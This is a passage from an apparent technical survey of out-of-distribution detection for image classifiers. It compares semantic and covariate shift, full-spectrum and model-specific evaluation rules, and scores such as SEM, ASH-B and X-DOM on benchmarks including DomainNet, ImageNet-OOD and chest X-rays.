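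The theorem covers only scores computed from the classifier's output. A Mahalanobis score on the three raw measurements would still respond to the wheels, which add 16 to the squared distance. A second theorem extends the idea to non-linear models, but it requires the covariate features to vary in the training data. It bounds how strongly the output can respond to such a feature, and the bound becomes a hundred times looser if the feature's range of variation is ten times narrower. The guarantee therefore does not cover an appearance that never occurred in training, such as pencil lines when all the training images were photographs.

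### The same images sorted by object and by domain

Long and colleagues tested the role of labels on real images using DomainNet, in which every image has an object label and a domain label. They chose five of its six domains and 300 of its 350 object classes as known. On these images they trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the domain.

Two tests then measured how well each network detected unfamiliar images. In the first test, these images showed the 50 remaining objects in the five known domains, and in the second, they showed known objects in the sixth domain. The table below gives the AUROC in percent when the sixth domain was Quickdraw, a set of simple doodles.

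| Score | New objects, object-trained | New objects, domain-trained | New domain, object-trained | New domain, domain-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.1 | 51.4 | 80.4 | 94.8 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.2 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 53.9 |

The domain-trained network was useless for finding new objects with any of the 15 detection methods in the experiment. Training on domain labels usually helped with finding a new domain, but not always. Nearest-neighbour distance fell to 53.9% when doodles were the new domain, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three training runs. Long and colleagues suggest that doodles can land close to one of the known domains when the features are organised by domain. With infographics as the new domain, three of ten scores also did better on the object-trained network.

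The object-trained network's reaction to a new domain depended heavily on the domain. The next table compares three held-out domains (all figures in percent).

| Held-out domain | Object accuracy, known domains | Object accuracy, held-out domain | AUROC for the new domain, softmax | AUROC for the new domain, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 69.4 | 14.5 | 80.4 | 86.4 |
| Infograph | 73.9 | 21.9 | 76.2 | 79.5 |
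| Clipart | 70.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 56.5 |

The new domain was easiest to detect where the network classified worst. Long and colleagues conclude that detection and generalisation conflict to some extent. Detection needs a large difference within the semantic difference space, which also lowers accuracy.

Three domains are a small sample, and the conflict concerns a single shift. A classifier that copes with clip art is not necessarily bad at finding new objects. The softmax AUROC for new objects in known domains hardly changed across the three experiments (75.1%, 76.3% and 73.1%). Whether a high AUROC for the new domain is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants doodles of known objects accepted would consider the 80.4% on Quickdraw a failure and would want a value close to the 53.0% on Clipart.

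A second experiment varied how finely the labels divide the images. Long and colleagues trained one network to distinguish 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds. For another network, they merged those breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested both networks on 26 unseen breeds. The energy score had an AUROC of 76.2% on the first network and 52.2% on the second. The second network had not been trained to distinguish breeds, so it treated the unseen ones as ordinary dogs.

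The breed classifier was also better at detecting objects other than dogs (97.8% compared with 80.7%). This comparison is less informative because the two networks were trained on different images, and other objects are easy to detect when every training image shows a dog.

However, a network can encode more than its training labels require. Long and colleagues froze the features of a network trained on ImageNet's object labels and trained a linear classifier on them to separate ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 96.4% for ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, and 98.7% for ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images. It had labelled examples of both ordinary and shifted images, an advantage that a detector normally lacks, but its accuracy shows that the features contained information about style and image quality. Even if we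 use the labels to define what counts as a new class, a network trained on them may still react to other changes in the images.

### A definition by image frequency

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define the two shifts without reference to classes. A low-pass filter blurs an image $x$ and leaves its coarse structure $x_L$. Subtracting this from the image gives the fine detail, $x_H = x - x_L$. With $P$ for the training distribution and $\hat P$ for the shifted one, the definitions are:

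$$\text{semantic shift:}\quad P(x_L) \neq \hat P(x_L), \quad P(x_H \mid x_L) \approx \hat P(x_H \mid x_L)$$

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad P(x_L) \approx \hat P(x_L), \quad P(x_H \mid x_L) \neq \hat P(x_H \mid x_L)$$

Sensor noise on photographs of dogs is a covariate shift by this definition, since the coarse shapes stay the same and the detail changes. Photographs of houses from the same camera are a semantic shift. Viviers and colleagues limit the definition to shifts within a domain, so it does not cover the change from photographs to sketches, which alters both the shapes and the detail.

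Defining semantic shift by coarse image structure can give different results from defining it by labels. Greyhounds and terriers have different outlines, so an unseen breed would be a semantic shift even for a classifier whose only label for them is "dog". A test set with many more elephants than the training set would also be a semantic shift. A contrast change that takes every pixel value from $x$ to $ax+b$ also takes the blurred image from $x_L$ to $ax_L+b$, which changes the distribution of the coarse structure. The definition would therefore make contrast a semantic shift, but Viviers and colleagues include it among the covariate shifts in their experiments.

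Their definition is better suited to a different task, checking whether the camera works. They train a generative model on uncorrupted images to estimate how probable the fine detail is given the coarse structure. Low probability turned out to be a poor sign of corruption. On corrupted images from a 200-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC was only 25.5%, far below chance. Blurred images have little detail, so the model assigns them a very high probability.

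Viviers and colleagues measure how far the log-probability lies from its training average in either direction, do the same for the size of its gradient, and add the two distances. This raised the AUROC to 72.3%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 74.9%. The method needs neither class labels nor a classifier.

### The case for accepting a known class in a new domain

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a sketch that clearly shows a dog. Full-spectrum detection, which Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed in 2022, requires the detector to accept the sketch, on the grounds that the correct label is among those the classifier can output and a good classifier should find it whatever the style of the image.

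Averly and Chao (2023) note in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that accepting every csID input assumes that the classifier gets all of them right, which is the weak point of this approach. They compared a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a version of CLIP that uses a similar network. The acceptance figures below use maximum softmax probability with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNet-A consists of images that an earlier classifier got wrong with high confidence.

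| Test images | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: accuracy | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

The ResNet-50 classifies only 24.1% of all sketches correctly. Even with the threshold in place, it accepts 65.7% of them, so at least 41.6% of all sketches are accepted but misclassified.

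Full-spectrum detection can be defended as a goal for future classifiers. Larger CLIP models come closer to it, and the largest one that Averly and Chao tested classified 59.6% of the sketches and 87.7% of ImageNet-R correctly. But CLIP's training data were very diverse, so sketches may not have been a new domain for it. The prospect of a better classifier is also of little help to someone who has to use the ResNet-50 today.

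### The case for rejecting it

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Covariate shift can make predictions unreliable, so they hold that detectors should flag it as well as new classes to warn users.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) give more detailed reasons in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Raising a warning may be easier than producing the right answer. Making a classifier more robust may also lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, although researchers disagree about this. Many detectors avoid this risk because they leave the classifier unchanged. Finally, users may want or need to know about some shifts even if the classifier handles them correctly, such as computer-generated images or failed attempts to manipulate it.

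Some images of known classes also have no single correct label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe a system for finding dangerous objects that labels a picture of a knife and a hat "hat" and treats it as safe. To test such cases, they collected 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known classes. Maximum softmax probability separated them from ordinary images with an AUROC of 67.5% on a ResNet-50 and 71.9% on a vision transformer. Photographs from the same source with only one of the selected classes gave results close to chance, so most of the separation came from the extra object.

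The objection to rejecting every csID input is that it discards correct answers. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 classifies 36% of images correctly and the largest CLIP model 88%. The policy also makes good classifiers look like bad detectors, because an evaluation that treats accepted sketches as errors penalizes a model for accepting sketches it can classify. Across three CLIP models, as accuracy on sketches rose from 35.5% to 48.2% and then 59.6%, the share of sketches that the softmax score accepted rose from 78.4% to 83.7% and then 87.4%, which such an evaluation would count as a decline.

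The size of the shift also matters. Mondal and colleagues tested 21 detectors on a ResNet-50. The best AUROC was 87.9% for ImageNet-R but only 58.8% for ImageNetV2, whose collectors followed criteria similar to the original ImageNet's. Since a ResNet-50 still classifies most of ImageNetV2 correctly, a user has little apparent reason to want those images rejected.

The case for rejecting csID inputs is strongest when the shift itself is the problem, as with a failing sensor or a manipulated image. If the only concern is a wrong label, there is less reason to reject them, because those the model classifies correctly do no harm.

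### Letting the classifier's accuracy decide

Averly and Chao propose that the decision should depend on the classifier in use. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true class $y$, the desired decision is

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The detector should always reject new-class inputs, because the classifier cannot output their label. It should accept a sketch of a dog if the classifier outputs "dog" and reject it if the classifier outputs "elephant". It should also reject ordinary photographs from the source domain that the classifier gets wrong. The two previous positions are special cases of this rule. Accepting all csID inputs is right if the classifier never errs on known classes, and rejecting them all is right if the classifier is perfect in the source domain and always wrong outside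 it.

Averly and Chao tested five scores on several networks and found that none was best at everything. Maximum softmax probability was generally best at separating correct from incorrect classifications, in both the source and the new domains, but not at detecting new classes. It was particularly difficult to accept correctly classified images from the new domains while rejecting misclassified source images.

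They also report that a classifier's correct answers are easier to tell from its errors when the classifier is more accurate on csID inputs. If so, better generalisation would help detection and the conflict would largely disappear. But their evidence uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted csID inputs that are classified correctly) with recall (the share of correctly classified csID inputs that the detector accepts). A detector that accepts every input does not separate correct answers from errors, yet its precision equals the accuracy $a$ and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is $2a/(1+a)$. This score rises from 39% at an accuracy of 24.1% to 93% at 87.7%, so part of the reported trend comes from how F1 depends on accuracy.

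Viviers and colleagues object that the model-specific rule gives every model its own criteria, which can vary widely on the same dataset, and that it doesn't help someone whose main aim is to find the shift. Both points are correct, but the first is a drawback only if the label "out of distribution" should describe the image itself. If the aim is to prevent wrong answers, whether an image counts as out of distribution should depend on the classifier.

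Another problem is that a classifier can be right by luck. A classifier of dogs and elephants that guesses on sketches will be right about half the time, and the rule requires accepting those correct guesses. This matters little with ImageNet's thousand classes, since a random guess is right once in a thousand times.

### One alarm for a whole batch

A hospital that has just installed a new scanner needs to know whether its classifier still works on the new images as a group, and may not need to know whether each image is out of distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues developed Detectron for this purpose in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). The test needs no labels for the new images. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, consider it the strongest method for batches of fewer than 100.

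The test looks for freedom to disagree. Applied to sketches of dogs and elephants, it would work like this:

1. Fine-tune further copies of the classifier to give the same answers as the original on data like the training photographs, but different answers on the batch of sketches.
2. Measure how often they manage to disagree on the sketches. If the photographs largely determine how a classifier must treat the sketches, the copies can't change those answers without also changing their answers on photographs.
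3. Compare this with the disagreement that the same procedure produces on an equally large batch of ordinary photographs. If the sketches allow significantly more, raise the alarm.

The alarm does not identify the images that caused it. A batch of houses could also trigger it, because photographs of dogs and elephants do little to determine which of the two labels a house should get. Free disagreement shows only that the training data do not determine the answer, so the original classifier may still be right. However, the test does not respond to harmless changes that a simple comparison of image statistics would flag, and it can help when no images from the new domain are labelled.

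### One hundred sketches under each rule

Suppose the classifier receives 100 sketches of dogs and elephants and gets 70 right. One detector accepts them all, another rejects them all, and a selective detector accepts 62 of the correctly classified sketches and 10 of the misclassified ones. The number of errors each detector makes depends on the rule for what counts as out of distribution. The last column uses a variant that Guille-Escuret and colleagues call error detection, which counts only the 30 misclassified sketches.

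| Detector | "Accept all" rule | "Reject all" rule | Model-specific rule | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Rejects all | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Selective | 28 | 72 | 18 | 10 |

For the selective detector, the model-specific count consists of 8 correctly classified sketches that it rejected and 10 misclassified ones that it accepted. The errors under the first two rules always add up to 100, so reducing one count raises the other by the same amount. The table omits the batch test because it makes a single decision for the whole batch. If the classifier normally gets 95% right, an alarm would be correct here.

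None of these counts reflects what errors cost. Suppose having a person look at a rejected sketch costs 1, and each wrong answer that gets through costs $w$. Accepting everything costs $30w$, rejecting everything costs 100, and the selective detector costs $10w + 28$. Accepting everything is cheapest if $w$ is below 1.4, rejecting everything is cheapest if $w$ is above 7.2, and the selective detector is cheapest in between. So even people who agree that wrong answers are the only problem may reasonably choose different policies if $w$ differs for them.

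### Where the threshold goes

The evaluations also differ in which inputs they compare.

| Evaluation | Should score high | Should score low | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Known classes in the source domain | New classes | Known classes in a new domain |
| Full-spectrum | Known classes in either domain | New classes | None |
| Detection of covariate shift | Known classes in the source domain | Known classes in a new domain | New classes, which have a separate test |
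| Error detection on corrupted images | Correctly classified source images | Misclassified corrupted images | Correctly classified corrupted images |
| Model-specific | Correctly classified images from either domain | Misclassified images and new classes | None |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues, Long and colleagues, and Mondal and colleagues all report AUROC for their shift tests, which requires no threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. A full-spectrum evaluator could either keep the usual threshold, set on the source domain, and count the csID inputs the detector rejects, or lower the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of known-class inputs from both domains together.

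In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the source-domain threshold of 0.355 rejected 26% of csID inputs and accepted 36% of new-class inputs from the source domain. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of an equal mixture of the two domains, it drops to −0.34. The detector then rejects only 9% of csID inputs but accepts 63% of those new-class inputs.

Averly and Chao raise the threshold by setting it to accept 95% of *correctly classified* source images. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 source photographs right. The conventional threshold rejects the 5 photographs with the lowest scores. The model-specific threshold rejects 4 of the 80 correctly classified photographs and every misclassified photograph that scores as low. If 10 misclassified photographs do, it rejects 14 in total. In Averly and Chao's experiment with a ResNet-50, the detector accepted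 a smaller share of new-class images at this higher threshold for all five scores, with the largest reduction for maximum softmax probability. But the 95% still refers only to the source domain, so the detector may reject a much larger share of correctly classified sketches if their scores are lower.

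## Detectors that react to appearance instead of class

In most standard benchmarks, only the new classes come from other datasets, so a detector can do well by reacting to a change in style alone.

### Detecting new classes from first-layer statistics

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far style alone can go. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first layer of such a network slides small filters over the image. Each filter $c$ produces a map of $H \times W$ values $z_{c,h,w}$, which record how strongly it responds at each position. The style score reduces every map to its mean and standard deviation:

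$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(z_{c,h,w}-\mu_c)^2}$$

Rearranging the values within a map changes neither their mean nor their standard deviation. These statistics therefore reflect properties like contrast and stroke thickness, but contain little information about whether the strokes form a 3 or a trouser leg. Let $x_n$ be the list of all these means and standard deviations. The score is the density $p(x_n)$ under a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to the $x_n$ of the training images.

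The style score was almost perfect on the standard test. On near-OOD images, which were letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), it had a mean AUROC of 99.78%, compared with 99.49% for energy and 96.06% for maximum softmax probability. These printed means don't quite match the results for the two datasets, which average 99.9%, 99.8% and 94.1%, but the order is the same. On far-OOD images of textures, objects and scenes, the style score reached 99.96%.

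So this benchmark does not require a detector to recognise digits. That doesn't prove that the softmax and energy detectors also rely on style, since two detectors can reach the same result in different ways. Testing this requires examples of known classes in a new style.

### Digits in another style

Yang, Zhou and Liu therefore added 9,298 handwritten digits from another collection, USPS, and 26,032 photographed house numbers from SVHN. All of them show digits from 0 to 9, so a full-spectrum detector must accept them. They kept the new-class images the same. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent.

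| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 96.06 | 36.12 | 98.77 | 54.93 |
| Energy | 99.49 | 31.56 | 99.84 | 54.20 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.85 | 69.76 | 99.39 | 67.53 |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector ranks pairs wrongly more often than correctly. At 31.56%, it scores a randomly chosen letter or piece of clothing as more familiar than a randomly chosen digit in 68% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this AUROC to 68.44%, but would lower the AUROC for the original MNIST digits from 99.49% to 0.51%.

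The average hides how badly the scores did on the added digits. If a share $w$ of the known-class images comes from the source domain, the full-spectrum figure is a weighted mean:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{source}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{csID}}$$

The test contained 10,000 MNIST digits and 35,330 added digits, so $w$ is 22% if every image counts equally. If both tests used the same network, the AUROC on the added digits must have been about 12% for energy and 19% for softmax. The energy score ranked a letter or a shoe as more familiar than a digit in a new style in almost nine out of ten pairs.

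The equation also shows that a full-spectrum result depends on how many csID images the evaluators include. With equal numbers of MNIST digits and added digits, the same energy score would have had an AUROC of 56%. Full-spectrum results from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

The classifier may cause part of the problem. A network trained only on white digits on a black background probably misclassifies many house numbers, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept images that its classifier gets wrong.

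### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Digits are a toy problem, so Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a medical benchmark. The classifier learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative images, all from one Spanish image bank. The csID images were X-rays from two other sources, one of them the Hannover Medical School. The near-OOD images were CT scans and bone X-rays.

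On these near-OOD images, the AUROC was 21.7% for softmax, 45.5% for energy and 80.0% for the Mahalanobis score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class X-rays, the softmax detector also accepted 98.4% of the CT scans and bone images.

The benchmark is less realistic than it looks. The two csID sets contain only 132 and 243 images, all of infected patients, so the benchmark can't test whether a detector would accept an uninfected patient from another hospital. CT scans are also a much easier case than the images a hospital would worry about, such as chest X-rays showing a different lung disease. The low scores can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone, because there is no standard test on the X-rays to compare them with.

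### Subtracting style from the score

The proposed remedy is a score called SEM, which tries to cancel out style. Suppose the network's features $x$ consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$, and that the two are independent:

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$$

The aim is to score an image by $\log p(x_s)$. Nobody knows how to isolate $x_s$, but under this assumption there is no need to:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

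Computing it takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune the classifier for ten epochs so that the first-layer statistics of training images move closer together, while those of artificially altered images move away. The altered images come from Mixup, which blends two pictures into one.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the last-layer features of the training images, with one component per known class. This gives $p(x)$.
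3. Fit the three-component mixture described above to the first-layer statistics. This gives $p(x_n)$.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has $\log p(x) = -20$ and $\log p(x_n) = -8$, so its SEM score is −12. In a sketch of the dog, the unfamiliar style lowers both terms by 15, to −35 and −23, and the score is still −12. A sketch of a house in the same style also has $\log p(x_n) = -23$, but its less familiar content lowers $\log p(x)$ to −50. Its score is −27, so the detector can reject the house while accepting the dog.

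This cancellation works only if the style affects both terms equally. The terms come from different layers, and a classifier's last layer may have discarded much of the style that the first layer still represents. If the sketch style lowers $\log p(x_n)$ by 40 instead of 15, the sketched dog scores +13 and the sketched house −2, so both look more familiar than the photograph of the dog. A very unusual style can therefore make the detector accept a new class.

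Independence also fails when some classes go with some styles. In general, the subtraction gives

$$\log p(x) - \log p(x_n) = \log p(x_s \mid x_n)$$

which is the probability of the content given the style. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of dogs and elephants, but 90% of the dogs stand on grass and 90% of the elephants on dust. Half of all images show an elephant, but only a tenth of those with grass do. An elephant on grass then scores $\log 0.1$ instead of $\log 0.5$, although both elephants and grass are common in training. If the known classes had such associations, SEM would penalise ordinary animals in the "wrong" surroundings.

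### Where SEM wins and where it loses

A third benchmark uses a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its csID images are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images, plus 10,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. The table gives the full-spectrum AUROC, in percent, for all three benchmarks.

| Test | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near-OOD | 36.1 | 31.6 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
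| Digits, far-OOD | 54.9 | 54.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Objects, near-OOD | 71.6 | 65.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Objects, far-OOD | 72.3 | 67.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| X-rays, near-OOD | 21.7 | 45.5 | 80.0 | 97.2 |
| X-rays, far-OOD | 29.7 | 53.2 | 82.4 | 81.7 |

SEM has the best near-OOD result on every benchmark, by a wide margin on digits and X-rays. Its far-OOD results are weaker. On the X-ray benchmark it comes slightly behind the Mahalanobis score, though on CIFAR-10, one of that benchmark's far-OOD datasets, the gap is 52.5% to 77.1%. On the object benchmark it has the best far-OOD AUROC but the worst far-OOD FPR95 of the scores tested, 89.9%, and it accepts 99.7% of MNIST digits as CIFAR-10 objects.

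On the standard digit test, where the known classes do not change style, SEM also has a lower AUROC than the other scores, about 94% for both near- and far-OOD images. At the usual threshold, it accepts 90.7% of the texture images, compared with 0.2% for energy. Under the same-domain assumption, an unfamiliar style is good evidence of a new class, but SEM does not use it.

On the digits, subtracting style raised the near-OOD AUROC by only 1.2 points, from 87.3% for $\log p(x)$ alone. It helped more on far-OOD images, raising the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the first-layer statistics alone did even better there, at 72.6%. Fine-tuning also mattered, since without it SEM reached 83.0% on near-OOD images and 56.7% on far-OOD images. Most of the strong near-OOD result therefore comes from modelling the last-layer features, and it gives little support to the independence assumption.

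### New classes without a new style

Full-spectrum tests add known classes in a new style. The opposite approach keeps the style fixed and changes only the class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) builds such a test for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. It takes the new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Both have the same sources and collection procedure, which should keep differences in style small.

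The larger collection has a problem of its own, though, because many of its "new" classes contain known-class images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed these in several rounds, using WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels:

- They removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the hierarchy. "Frozen dessert", for example, had to go because "ice cream" is a known class.
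- They removed every class under "organism". Here the hierarchy mixes biological and everyday categories, so it does not record that a herbivore may be one of the known "cattle".
- They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and then a cat is hardly new.
- They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. This excluded violas, which look like violins, and aqualungs, which nearly always appear on a scuba diver. A final review of six hours removed images that were probably mislabelled.

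This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The next table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O, the comparison set in the first column, also contains hand-checked new classes, but from a different image source. The last two columns compare the new classes with known classes in other styles.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD |
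|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

Maximum logit scores an input by its largest logit, without applying the softmax. Maximum cosine compares the direction of the features with the direction of each class's weights. ASH-B sets all but the largest features to zero, replaces the ones it keeps with their average, and then computes the energy.

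On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. Several years of improvements almost disappear on ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes share the old ones' style. There, ASH-B is 0.3 points worse than the baseline, ViM is level with it, and the largest gain is 0.9 points, for maximum cosine. (The paper's text gives the best gain as 0.7 points, which is the figure for maximum logit.)

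The results are even worse in the last two columns, where all the scores have an AUROC below 50%. They usually rank an unknown object in an ordinary photograph above a known object in a sketch or other rendition. The softmax baseline is closest to chance.

### Is it really the style?

The gains on ImageNet-OOD could also be smaller because its classes are harder. The baseline also drops, from 84.6% to 79.8%. To compare the two kinds of shift more fairly, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured the distance from each shifted image to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different dataset. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance and computed the AUROC of each group.

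As expected, more distant images were easier to detect. But energy, ViM and ReAct (a score that caps unusually large features) detected known objects in new styles better than new objects at the same distance. The difference was statistically significant for all three scores in a regression that accounts for distance. This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, although whether two images are equally distant depends on the network used to measure distance.

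A single photograph of an ostrich, chosen to make the point, shows how a small change to an image can affect detection scores. The classifier recognised the original, which ranked above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on every score. After a simple zoom, the classifier still output "ostrich" with 98% confidence, but the photograph ranked above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images by softmax score, 83.7% by energy and only 61.6% by ViM.

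The last check used networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so any detector attached to it should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they treated strongly blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, and they tended to treat ImageNet-R images as familiar too. Part of the sensitivity to appearance therefore exists before training. That part cannot explain everything, because detectors on trained networks treat ImageNet-R images as *less* familiar than ordinary ones.

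Even the small gains on ImageNet-OOD may be of little use. Maximum logit's 0.7-point advantage over softmax comes from ranking *misclassified* ImageNet photographs higher, not from ranking the new classes lower. If the goal is to accept only correct answers, softmax scores 86.9% and maximum logit 84.1%.

Cleaning the dataset removed all organisms and all close relatives of known classes, leaving new classes that people can easily recognise as different, such as fried eggs and capacitors. The results therefore do not show which score would best detect a new species of bird.

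### Backgrounds that go with a class

Besides rejecting familiar objects in new surroundings because they are sensitive to style, detectors have a related fault of accepting new objects when the surroundings are familiar. This second fault arises from a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. A 2021 paper by Ming, Yin and Li examined how spurious correlations affect detection. It also inspired the near- and far-OOD groups in the Yang, Zhou and Liu benchmarks.

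The grass and dust from the earlier example show how the fault can arise. Suppose a classifier has learned to add 2 to the logit of the animal it recognises and 3 to the logit of the animal that usually appears on that background:

| Image | Dog logit | Elephant logit | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant on dust | 0 | 5 | 99% |
| Elephant on grass | 3 | 2 | 73% (as "dog") |
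| House on grass | 3 | 0 | 95% (as "dog") |

Any threshold that accepts the elephant on grass also accepts the house on grass. The elephant and its background indicate different classes, which lowers the detector's confidence, but the house image has no animal to conflict with the grass. A standard test would reveal this problem only if it included houses on grass. Testing with houses on city streets would make the detector look better than it is.

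### Adding the background on purpose

One line of work treats the background as useful evidence. Ding, Pang and Shen (2023), in *Background Matters*, argue that existing detectors neglect it, and propose X-DOM, which gives the background a score of its own. It works as follows:

1. Take a classifier for $K$ known classes and compute which parts of each training image contributed most to its correct label. Mark those parts as object and the rest as background.
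2. Train a second network to label every pixel, either with the image's class or with an extra class, $K+1$, for background.
3. Turn this network back into an image classifier by averaging its features over the whole picture. The logit of the extra class is now the domain score $S_d$, which is high for familiar backgrounds.
4. Add it to an ordinary score $S_h$ such as energy:

$$S(x) = S_h(x) + \frac{S_d(x)}{T}$$

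The constant $T$, 2.5 by default, controls the weight of the background. For scores based on softmax probabilities, the formula uses $\log S_d$ instead of $S_d$.

The improvements on standard benchmarks are large. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| New-class images | CIFAR-10: energy | CIFAR-10: background only | CIFAR-10: both | CIFAR-100: energy | CIFAR-100: background only | CIFAR-100: both |
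|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 42.0 | 38.2 | 19.9 | 64.3 | 89.2 | 54.0 |
| SVHN | 19.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Places365 | 25.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 74.8 | 26.6 | 48.9 |
| Textures | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 39.2 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

On house numbers, scenes and textures, the background score alone always outperforms the energy score. Adding energy to the background score usually makes the result worse, because information about the object mostly interferes with detection on these test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and Places365 as the new classes, adding energy raises FPR95 from 26.6% to 48.9%.

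The two CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection and look alike, so the background should help little in telling them apart. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the background score accepts 89.2% of the new-class images, close to the 95% expected by chance. The combined score still accepts fewer than energy does, 54.0% compared with 64.3%. Ding and colleagues suggest that training on individual pixels also gives the network better features for objects. That would help in any domain, but it is a separate effect from recognising backgrounds.

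The best choice of $T$ supports the same conclusion. Giving the background less weight helps when the new classes come from the same collection and hurts when they come from Places365, so a developer who doesn't know which case to expect can't choose the right weight.

The gains on house numbers, scenes and textures show how much a detector can improve on these benchmarks by detecting a change of domain. Relying on such changes is legitimate if the known classes will always have familiar backgrounds, as they might on a factory line with a fixed camera. The main experiments include no known-class images from a new domain. A low background score would push the detector towards rejecting such images, so X-DOM would probably do worse on them than the score it builds on.

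### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

The digit results are from 2022 and come from a tiny network. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark later brought full-spectrum testing to ImageNet, and Guglielmo and Masana (2026) used its framework to compare more than 20 scores in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their standard ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50. Their full-spectrum tables don't list the network or the csID datasets, so the comparison below assumes the network was the same. Each figure is a percentage averaged over five sets of new classes.

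| Score | AUROC, standard | AUROC, full-spectrum | FPR95, standard | FPR95, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 | 72.2 |
| Energy | 84.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.7 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 80.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.6 | 66.3 | 48.8 | 67.1 |
| ViM | 84.4 | 69.1 | 43.3 | 62.6 |
| GradNorm | 83.3 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 69.6 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 | 40.9 | 61.6 |
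| ASH-S | 89.7 | 76.3 | 35.1 | 56.5 |

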